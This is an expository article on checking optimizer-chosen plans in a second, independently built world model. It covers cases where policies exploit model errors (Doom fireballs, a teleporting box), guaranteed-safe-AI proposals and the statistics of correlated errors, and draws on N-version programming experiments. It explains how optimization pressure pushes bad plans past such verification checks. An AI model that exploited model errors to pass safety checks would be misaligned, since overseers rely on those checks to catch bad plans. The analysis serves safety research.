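# Correlated errors between independently built world models

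## Checking a plan in a second world model

A world model is a program or trained neural network that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. Given the position of a robot arm and a list of motor commands, for example, it forecasts where the arm and the objects near it will end up. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as epidemic simulators and the equations of motion behind an aircraft controller. Others are neural networks trained on recordings of actions and their results until their forecasts match the recordings. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Later systems include DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play without access to the rules of its games, and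 NVIDIA's Cosmos, a simulator for robotics and other physical tasks.

In the survey's notation, a world model is a probability distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r after action a in state s. To forecast more than one step, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action, a procedure called a rollout. Any errors in the predicted state are fed back too. *WoVR* (2026), a paper on training robots in learned models, describes long rollouts in which early errors build up until the model predicts success for an attempt that really fails.

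A plan is a sequence of actions, or a policy that picks each action from the latest observation, that someone proposes to use in the real world. Producing a plan with a world model requires an optimizer. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the optimizer rolls the current plan out in the model, scores the predicted outcome, changes the plan to improve the score, and repeats. The number of rollouts varies widely between methods. In the paper's comparison, its own planner, which had learned how to revise plans, used nine rollouts for each decision, while the strongest rival method used 9,000.

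None of these rollouts is run in the real world, so a plan's predicted score can rise either because the plan got better or because it now leads to a situation where the model's errors inflate the score. The optimizer uses only the predicted score, so it favours both kinds of increase equally.

### The fireballs in Doom

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a task from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

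Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. These two networks made up the world model. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm that tried many variants and favoured those with the longest predicted survival.

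In early experiments, the controller found a way to win that does not exist in Doom. In some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements extinguished it. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this partly to the training data, because a controller that fools the model usually does so by visiting states far from any in the recordings, where the predictions are poor. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which they compared to having access to the game engine's memory.

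Their partial remedy was noise. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are, and they trained controllers at several values.

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives 210 steps in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures was no better than playing at random. The 0.10 row is weak evidence about the fireball trick, though, because at that temperature the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. Nearly any policy gets an almost perfect score there without a clever search. Both faults allow exploits, which are plans that score well in a model because the model is wrong about them.

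Policies also exploit errors in larger models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter world model, learned from recordings of a real humanoid robot, to train a policy to lift a box. In one simulated rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and drew the box in by an "invisible force". The team ran these exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra data, the final policy succeeded in eight of ten attempts on the real robot.

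Writing the model by hand does not remove the problem either. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount how some agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine written by people, learned to surf across the arena on top of boxes, while others pushed ramps out through the walls. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable once the set of candidate policies is large. An exploit also looks like progress in the model. *PlayWorld* (2026), another robotics paper, warns that performance can appear to improve in the model while the success rate on real robots falls.

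### What a proof about a plan covers

One response is to require a proof of safety instead of a high score. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that do this with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not, and no output is used without the verifier's approval.

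One example is a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, and its specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The system must verify that each order's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

By definition, the guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". Suppose somebody had proved that the 2018 Doom agent survives in its learned model. The proof could be flawless and the agent would still die in the game, because the proof applies only to the learned model, in which fireballs go out, unlike in the game.

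Dalrymple and his co-authors want the guarantee to account for the model's uncertainty. By their calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that is about 37 percent, so even a good model supports only a weak guarantee over a long plan. The calculation also assumes that ε holds for the particular plan being checked. An error rate estimated from ordinary behaviour can be far too low for a plan that an optimizer picked, because high predicted scores and model errors tend to occur together.

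They also recommend watching the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the model. That is sensible, but the warning comes only after the plan has begun.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in the same spirit as this agenda, called Safeguarded AI. ARIA (2025) announced that the programme would shift its focus to general tools for modelling and proof because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow less likely than before, and notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The world model is one of the largest of those assumptions.

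### Accept or reject

It makes sense to check a plan in a second world model when the first may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, using self-driving cars as an example. A guard that simulates each proposed manoeuvre before the car carries it out won't catch errors in the model it uses for the simulation. They suggest adding a safety system that builds a different, perhaps simpler, model of the road. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the safety system might register an unknown obstruction and make the car change lanes.

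For a whole plan, the safeguard has four steps:

1. An optimizer searches for a plan in one world model, the planning model, and returns the plan with the best predicted result.
2. The developers freeze the plan. If it is a policy, its parameters stay fixed from this point on.
3. They run the frozen plan once in a second world model, the checking model, which other people built and to which the optimizer has had no access.
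4. They compare the predicted outcome with a standard they set beforehand, and accept or reject the plan.

Checking a plan "once" means reaching one verdict, which may take many rollouts if the checking model contains randomness. Sending a rejected plan back for repair and checking it again breaks the procedure, because each verdict gives the optimizer information about the checking model. Repeated retries also make the checking model part of the search, which weakens the check even if new plans don't use earlier verdicts. Suppose the checking model mistakenly passes one bad plan in a hundred, and its errors are independent across attempts. After a hundred attempts with bad plans, the chance that at least one has passed is 63 percent.

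A plan is good if it would meet the standard in reality and bad if it would not, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Checking model accepts | Checking model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is good** | A good plan goes ahead | False rejection: a good plan is lost |
| **Plan is bad** | **False acceptance: a bad plan goes ahead** | The check catches a bad plan |

False rejections are a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby worry about emergency brakes that fire unnecessarily and perhaps cause a rear-end collision, and a checking model that rejected every plan would be perfectly safe but useless. But false acceptance defeats the purpose of the check, and it leaves people more confident in a bad plan than they were before.

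Every bad plan that reaches the checking model has already scored well in the planning model, so it exploits an error in that model. The usefulness of the check therefore depends on how often the checking model approves bad plans that the planning model has already misjudged, not on how often it approves bad plans in general.

A second check is attractive because of a rule given by Dalrymple and colleagues. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent checks that each miss one case in a hundred would therefore both miss the same case only once in ten thousand. But if the second check misses everything the first misses, they still jointly miss one in a hundred, and the second adds nothing. The rule therefore depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word in at least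 three senses.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Calling two world models "independent" often means only that separate teams built them, which anyone with access to the records can confirm. Their errors may still be correlated. In the N-version experiments, several people or teams separately wrote the same program, and the programs failed together more often than would be expected by chance. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose only that a different model will "fail somewhat independently". They add that although systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, it is hard to show that diversity helps in a particular case, or by how much.

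A stricter meaning of independence concerns the models' errors on ordinary plans, which are plans nobody selected for a high score in either model. To measure these errors, one runs a collection of ordinary plans with known real outcomes in both models and subtracts the real score from each predicted score. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are proportional. Each error has a part that both models make on the same plan, called the shared error, and a part that only one model makes, called the private error. A low ρ on ordinary plans is a good sign for checking other ordinary plans in a second model.

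Measuring the error correlation ρ on ordinary plans can still miss the errors that matter most. Suppose one ordinary plan in a thousand leads to a situation that both models overrate in the same way, while their errors are unrelated everywhere else. A test on 500 ordinary plans has a 61 percent chance of including no such plan, in which case it would probably find a ρ near zero. But an optimizer searches for the plans that the planning model rates highest. If the models overrate the situation by enough, a thorough search will nearly always choose a plan that leads to it, and the checking model will approve that plan.

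Suppose a second team had built its own Doom model in 2018 from its own 10,000 games of random play. If the fireballs went out because of a quirk in the first model's weights, the second model would probably have shown the player getting hit. If they went out because random play contains too few examples of what happens in those positions, the second model would have lacked the same information and might well have shown the trick working too. A test on ordinary games might not have distinguished between these two causes.

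The safeguard therefore has its full value only if the two models' errors are uncorrelated on plans selected to exploit the planning model. The checking model will still make mistakes on such plans, perhaps many, but the search will not have steered the plan toward them. Uncorrelated errors on these plans are the strictest form of independence and also the hardest to establish, because someone has to run the bad plans to get their real outcomes. Amigo and colleagues could do that with a robot and a box, but running bad plans on a DNA synthesizer could be dangerous.

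Models from separate teams can come to share errors through common assumptions and code, through common training data, and through common methods.

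## How much of an exploited error carries over to the second model

Any two world models that differ in a way that matters will disagree about which of two plans is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this precise by defining two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. The real world can take the place of one model, in which case an optimizer that relies on the other can choose the worse policy of the pair.

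The paper's result about large sets of policies applies to any set that includes some policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Any two models are exploitable on such a set unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because, if the models disagree about the direction in which a small change to a policy improves its score fastest, some small change raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other. If they agree about that direction everywhere, they rank the policies identically. The result also holds for the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best, so removing the poor policies first doesn't help.

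A reversed ranking is harmless if the two policies are nearly tied, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, which makes 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The distance δ between two models is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of next states, after the same state and action. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

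H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20 and H is 11 steps.

The proof includes a two-state example that reaches this limit exactly. A machine earns one point per step until it breaks. In one model, the left lever is harmless and each pull of the right lever breaks the machine with probability 0.01. In the other model, the levers are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, the first model scores "always left" at 11 and "always right" at 10, and the second model reverses these scores. At a horizon of 100, the scores are 100 and about 50, so an error of one percentage point per step makes the two models' scores for the same policy differ by about half the total reward.

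With ε = 1 the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a δ about a hundred times smaller. δ is the distance between the model and the truth at the worst state and action, not the average distance. In the Doom model, fireballs went out in situations where the real game would almost certainly have kept them burning. A distance near 1 in a single such situation reduces the safe horizon to about 1 + ε, or two steps when ε is 1.

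### Two models can agree and both be wrong

The theorem compares two models at a time, whereas the safeguard involves the planning model, the checking model and the world. Both models will be exploitable relative to the world. The check's value depends on whether the same plans exploit both, which the theorem does not determine.

Suppose the left lever breaks the machine, but the planning model has the levers swapped. The optimizer picks "always left", with a predicted score of 11 and a real score of 10. A checking model with the same mix-up also predicts 11, so it doesn't reveal the error. Another checking model might be equally far from the world (δ = 0.01 for both) because it is wrong about a third lever. This plan never touches that lever, so the second checking model would correctly predict 10 and reveal the error.

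Comparing the two models' scores doesn't show how much error they share either. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the true value and leaves only the difference between the models' errors. If both models overrate a plan by 40 points, that difference is zero.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a case where two models share no data and still agree perfectly on a false prediction. The decision is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a dose. Say the true benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. One team tries a very large number of random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The fit looks excellent, with a typical error of about 6 points. But the line keeps rising up to a dose of 1, so an optimizer picks that dose, where the predicted benefit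 is 99.5 and the real benefit is 0. A second team gathers its own data, fits the same kind of line, gets the same slope and confirms the prediction of 99.5.

A more flexible model would follow the plunge, but Bastani and colleagues show that the problem can persist even when the model family contains the truth. In their second example, nearly all past refugees went to one of two towns. The records show that some personal trait helps people find work, but give little evidence of whether it helps everywhere or only in that town. Ridge regression, a standard technique for stabilizing estimates, attributes half the effect to each explanation. Two models trained on separate samples make the same split, so both predict a nonexistent benefit from matching people to towns.

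### The carry-over formula

How much of the planning model's error should one expect to find in the checking model? Write each model's score for a plan as the plan's true value V plus an error:

planning score = V + a

checking score = V + b

Suppose that over the candidate plans both errors average zero, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. The checking error then always splits into two pieces:

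b = ρ(σ_B/σ_A) · a + e

The first piece is proportional to the planning error. The remainder, e, is independent of a and has mean zero and standard deviation σ_B√(1 − ρ²).

Now the optimizer compares n plans and takes the one with the highest planning score. This favours plans with a large V and plans with a large a. It does not favour any particular e, provided that e is also unrelated to V. So for the chosen plan e still averages zero, while a no longer does. Taking averages on both sides gives

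expected checking error = ρ(σ_B/σ_A) × expected planning error.

The statisticians David and Galambos established the underlying result, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates for a problem in database search. The formula doesn't depend on n, so searching harder increases the planning error but doesn't change the fraction of it that carries over to the second model.

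The fraction of an exploited error that carries over to the second model depends on that model's accuracy as well as on ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and equally accurate models, half the error carries over. This rises to all of the error if the second model's errors are spread twice as widely as the first's, and falls to a quarter if they are spread half as widely.

One name for the tendency of a winning option to disappoint is the "optimizer's curse", a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing in 2006. The carry-over formula describes how much of the winner's overestimate also appears in a second model's estimate.

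Suppose there are 10,000 plans that are all equally bad, with a true value of 0, and both models' errors have a standard deviation of 1. The checking model accepts a plan if it predicts a score of at least 3. Because the plans are equally bad, the optimizer picks the one with the largest planning error. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulations to put the largest of 10,000 standard normal draws at about 3.85 on average. Holding the planning error at 3.85 gives the following results.

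| Error correlation ρ | Expected checking error | Spread around it | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.87 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 0.44 | 86% |

At ρ = 0, the checking model rarely passes a bad plan, and exploiting the first model's error doesn't change that rate. A correlation of 0.5, which many people would call fairly independent, makes the checking model about 80 times as likely to pass the plan. At 0.8, the expected checking error is above the threshold, and the check passes a bad plan more often than it stops one.

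The example is pessimistic in one respect, because all its plans are equally bad and the search has nothing good to find. If true values also varied normally with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors, the best of 10,000 plans would score about 5.4 in the planning model, and on average half of that score would be true value. This even split depends on the errors being normal. Heavy-tailed errors produce extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of the true values and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with them, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold falls towards that of an average option as the threshold rises. A very strong search then selects plans almost entirely for their errors, so the example's equally bad plans fairly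 describe what reaches the checking model.

### Searching harder

The table above fixes the planning error at its average, but this error is the largest of n errors and varies from one search to the next. The next table gives exact results, averaged over all possible values of the planning error, for three search strengths, again with equally bad plans and a threshold of 3.

| Plans compared | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
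|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 11% | 55% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 92% | 99.8% |

With ten plans, correlation hardly matters. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which the largest of ten errors averages 1.54, and an error that small seldom gets a plan past a threshold of 3 in any model. Even an exact copy of the planning model would accept the chosen plan only 1.3 percent of the time. With a million plans, a copy would accept it practically every time, and a model with ρ = 0.8 would accept it 92 percent of the time. Only the acceptance rate in the ρ = 0 column doesn't depend on how many plans the optimizer searched.

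The planning error grows slowly with the number of plans searched. By the same formula, it averages 4.87 for a million plans, only about one standard deviation more than for 10,000. At ρ = 0.8, this increase raises the false acceptance rate from 55 to 92 percent because the carried-over error was already close to the threshold.

Developers could respond by raising the threshold. To keep false acceptance at one in a hundred with ρ = 0.8 and a million plans, the threshold would have to be about 5.4, compared with 2.3 for uncorrelated errors. Developers would need to know ρ to set it, and they would reject every good plan with a predicted score between 2.3 and 5.4. A fixed threshold that worked with last year's optimizer can also fail with a newer one, even though neither model has changed.

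A plan passes the checking model if its score is good enough, even if other plans score higher. The chosen plan's average checking score keeps rising with n whenever ρ is above zero. *Conditional Limits of W_p scale Mixture Distributions* (2008) gives the limiting behaviour for normal scores. In a very large search, the chosen plan's checking error centres on ρ√(2 ln n), with a spread that stays at √(1 − ρ²). The top plan in one model is still rarely the top plan in the other. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that among about 190 candidates, ρ has to be roughly 0.92 before the same one has an even chance of coming first on both scores.

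Real optimizers rarely draw plans at random and keep the best. Evolutionary algorithms build on earlier successes, and gradient methods follow the slope of the predicted score, so a few thousand rollouts may reach errors that random sampling would need billions of tries to find. The carry-over formula still applies if the errors remain jointly normal with the same ρ, but that is a big assumption when the optimizer has moved into situations that neither team considered when measuring ρ.

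### What secrecy protects

Hiding the checking model from the optimizer and consulting it only once both prevent the search from selecting for a favourable remainder e in the formula. As long as no information about the checking model has reached the search, the chosen plan is no more likely than any other to have a favourable e.

Hiding the checking model from the optimizer can greatly reduce how often a bad plan passes the check. Suppose the two models' errors are uncorrelated, but the optimizer can query both and picks the plan with the highest combined score. Out of 10,000 equally bad plans, the one it picks has an expected error of about 2.7 in each model and passes the checking model's threshold of 3 about 35 percent of the time. When the checking model is hidden, the chosen plan passes 0.1 percent of the time.

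Hiding the checking model helps far less at ρ = 0.8. An optimizer that can query both models gets a bad plan accepted more than 90 percent of the time, and hiding the checking model only reduces this to 55 percent. When both models are equally accurate, the error they share accounts for 80 percent of the variance at this correlation. A planning error of 3.85 therefore consists, on average, of 3.08 of shared error and 0.77 of error private to the planning model. When the checking model evaluates the plan, the 3.08 remains, but the 0.77 is replaced by the checking model's own private error, which is zero on average. The optimizer cannot distinguish shared error from private error, but it can exploit the shared part without querying the checking model because the same error is in the planning model.

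Training the checking model on separate data gives it different random noise but leaves in place whatever error comes from the method. Bastani and colleagues studied this in a simulation of refugee resettlement. They trained models on 33,000 simulated past placements across 43 locations, then used an optimizer to assign 1,000 new arrivals to maximize predicted employment. By construction, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate, but one planning model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicted a gain of around 60 percent.

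Bastani and colleagues then retrained each kind of model 250 times on resampled versions of the training data and used the new models to score the assignment the original had chosen. This is a weak check because the resampled data sets overlap heavily. For the boosted trees, the false gain shrank but remained large. For a type of random forest, most of it vanished, although sizeable errors remained in other versions of the simulation. For a simple regression model, the retrained copies repeated the false gain in full. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the regression being both the wrong shape for the problem and stable, a property analysts often cite as evidence that a model is sound. Each retraining therefore reproduced the same mistake.

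The simulation tests a way of evaluating assignments. It is not evidence that real resettlement algorithms fail, but it is relevant to common practice. Bastani and colleagues examined 53 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used models both to optimize a decision and to estimate its benefit. In 35 of them, the same model was used for both steps. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, and each of the 53 used the same family of model for both steps.

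### The same correlation can hide different extremes

The calculations so far assume jointly normal errors, for which ρ describes the whole relationship between the two models. In general, ρ does not determine how often both errors are very large together, which matters because an optimizer picks from the extremes. Haugh (2016), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, plots 5,000 points from each of two joint distributions. In both, each variable follows the same bell curve and the correlation is about 0.7, but in one the two variables are visibly more likely to be very large together. If these were the errors of two world models, neither testing each model alone nor measuring ρ would distinguish the two cases.

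The usual measure of this behaviour is the coefficient of upper tail dependence, λ. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (Khorrami Chokami and Kratz, 2023) defines it using the probability that one variable is in its top 1 percent, given that the other is in its own top 1 percent. As the cutoff shrinks to the top 0.1 percent, the top 0.01 percent and so on, this probability approaches λ. For jointly normal variables, λ is zero for every ρ below 1.

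A simple change produces a very different λ. Draw two jointly normal errors, then divide both by the same random number, which is occasionally close to zero. When it is, both errors become huge. The result is a joint Student t distribution, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often the magnification happens. For world models, one can think of the random number as the familiarity of the situation a plan leads to. Some situations are hard to predict for everybody, an idea that the difficulty function makes exact for computer programs. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the formula

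λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom.

The next table compares the two distributions, using three degrees of freedom for the heavier-tailed one. For plans whose planning error is in the largest 0.01%, it shows how often the checking error is also in its own largest 0.01%.

| Error correlation ρ | Jointly normal errors | Heavier-tailed errors |
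|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 54% |

The top row is the most worrying for anyone relying on a measured ρ. The heavier-tailed errors there are uncorrelated, because when one model overrates a plan, the other is equally likely to overrate or underrate it. But the other model's error is probably large, and half the time a large error will be in the plan's favour. Joint extreme errors are therefore more than a thousand times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

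A λ of zero doesn't guarantee safety either. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that two variables can have a λ of zero and still be dependent in the extremes. For example, jointly normal errors with ρ = 0.8 have a λ of zero because the more extreme one model's error is, the less likely the other's is to be as extreme. But the checking model still accepts the best of a million bad plans 92 percent of the time, because its error can be much less extreme and still push a plan over the threshold.

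## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Finding out how strongly the errors of two separately built models correlate requires experiments. Software engineers have run experiments of this kind since the 1970s because of N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The finished versions run on the same inputs, and a voting program outputs the majority answer.

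Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the technique in 1978. Avizienis later stated its "fundamental conjecture" that if the programmers work independently, there is a low probability that two or more versions will make similar errors at the same moment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson point out that nobody can test a "low probability" without a number. Statistical independence can be tested, and it means that learning that one version has failed on an input does not change the probability that another has failed on it too.

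If three versions failed independently, each on one input in a thousand, a majority vote among them would be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. Some supporters of the technique therefore argued that the versions would need less testing than a single program, or that testers could take an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed on it. Anyone who trusts a plan because two world models predict that it will succeed is relying on the same argument.

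### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the specification of a simple anti-missile program to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Counting the intermediate results, each run produces 241 yes-or-no answers.

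The students could consult textbooks but not each other. They received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers, and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 answers differed from the 28th program's.

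The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. To get the number of coincident failures to expect, Knight and Leveson started from each version's own failure rate pᵢ. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, so the probability of two or more failures is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this comes to about 127 coincident failures over a million inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

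To judge whether chance could explain the gap, they divided it by its standard deviation:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed count and n the number of inputs. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. They got 100.51.

For someone using one program to check another, the more useful number is how often a second version fails on inputs where the first fails. The published counts imply a rate of 1.8 percent, averaged over all pairs, compared with about 0.05 percent if failures were independent. A second version was therefore about 36 times as likely to fail on these inputs as independence would predict, though it still handled 98 percent of them correctly.

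A single version failed on an average of 702 inputs per million, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 37. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, it would have reduced them by a factor of more than 600.

Averages hide large differences between pairs, though. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3. All 71 of version 7's failures recurred in two Irvine programs. But version 16, also from Irvine, shared none of version 8's failures. A developer with one checking program has only one pair, and could not have told from how these programs were developed whether the two would fail on the same inputs.

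### Same mistakes, different mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. These shared faults tended to be misconceptions, while the faults confined to one program were often slips, such as typing the wrong variable in a list of coordinates.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but cosines barely change near 0 and 180 degrees, so rounding can make two different angles look equal. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

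Programs that share a mistake may still rarely fail together. Four programs contained the cosine fault, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also found correlated failures caused by apparently different logical errors. Some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the problem, so programmers can make different mistakes in handling them.

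An engineer who compares two programs line by line and finds no common bug has not shown that they fail independently. Two world models with no equation in common could likewise fail together if some situations are hard to model by any method. Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would not have done much to reduce shared failures among the programs.

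### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment. They thought Knight and Leveson had studied classroom programmers following a casual process with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs, and that they had limited the acceptance tests to 200 to avoid removing the faults they were studying. Their programs also failed less often than the critics' programs, on 0.07 percent of inputs compared with 27 percent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although they allow that Kelly may have picked difficult inputs. A study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suspect that people who write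 test cases overlook the same things as people who write programs.

The critics had their own study at UCLA, in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. This count is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seems, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team published no test of whether the failures were independent. The 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

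In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were identical. These numbers are very small, but they fit a pattern in which testing removes the faults unique to one version and leaves the shared ones. If world models behave the same way, two that have both passed a long validation could have more correlated errors than before, even though each has become more accurate.

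The critics also said that nobody could repeat the experiment. By the time Knight and Leveson replied, a NASA-led group that included Kelly had run a similar one with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

That leaves open how much extra versions help in any given system, which is hard to measure by testing when the software is very reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities that aircraft need. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in 100 million.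 To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is less than ten times as high, a tester would need about 30 million inputs in a row without a joint failure. For a world model, each input would be a plan with a known real outcome.

### The difficulty function

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already presented a theory that explains these results. It considers the population of programmers who might write the program. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x.

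Now pick a programmer at random, and pick an input at random from those the program will meet in use. The program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Next, pick a second programmer without regard to the first. On a particular input x each program fails with probability θ(x), and since neither choice affected the other, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

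P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step uses the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that two programs fail together if their failures are independent, so the excess equals the variance of the difficulty function. This variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who work in perfect isolation will, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

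Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each program has a 0.1 probability of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs, or one in a thousand. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times higher.

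The second program fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs, but on 0.0001/0.001 = 10 percent of the inputs on which the first one fails. This rate is higher because the first program fails only on hard inputs, and any program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input.

The formula describes the average pair. Two particular programs can fail on entirely separate inputs, as versions 8 and 16 did, even when the variance is large.

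Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how variance in difficulty affects a voting system. They invented a plausible difficulty function in which programs fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average and no input has a difficulty above 0.1. Bringing the majority's failure rate below one in a billion would then take seventeen versions, not the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

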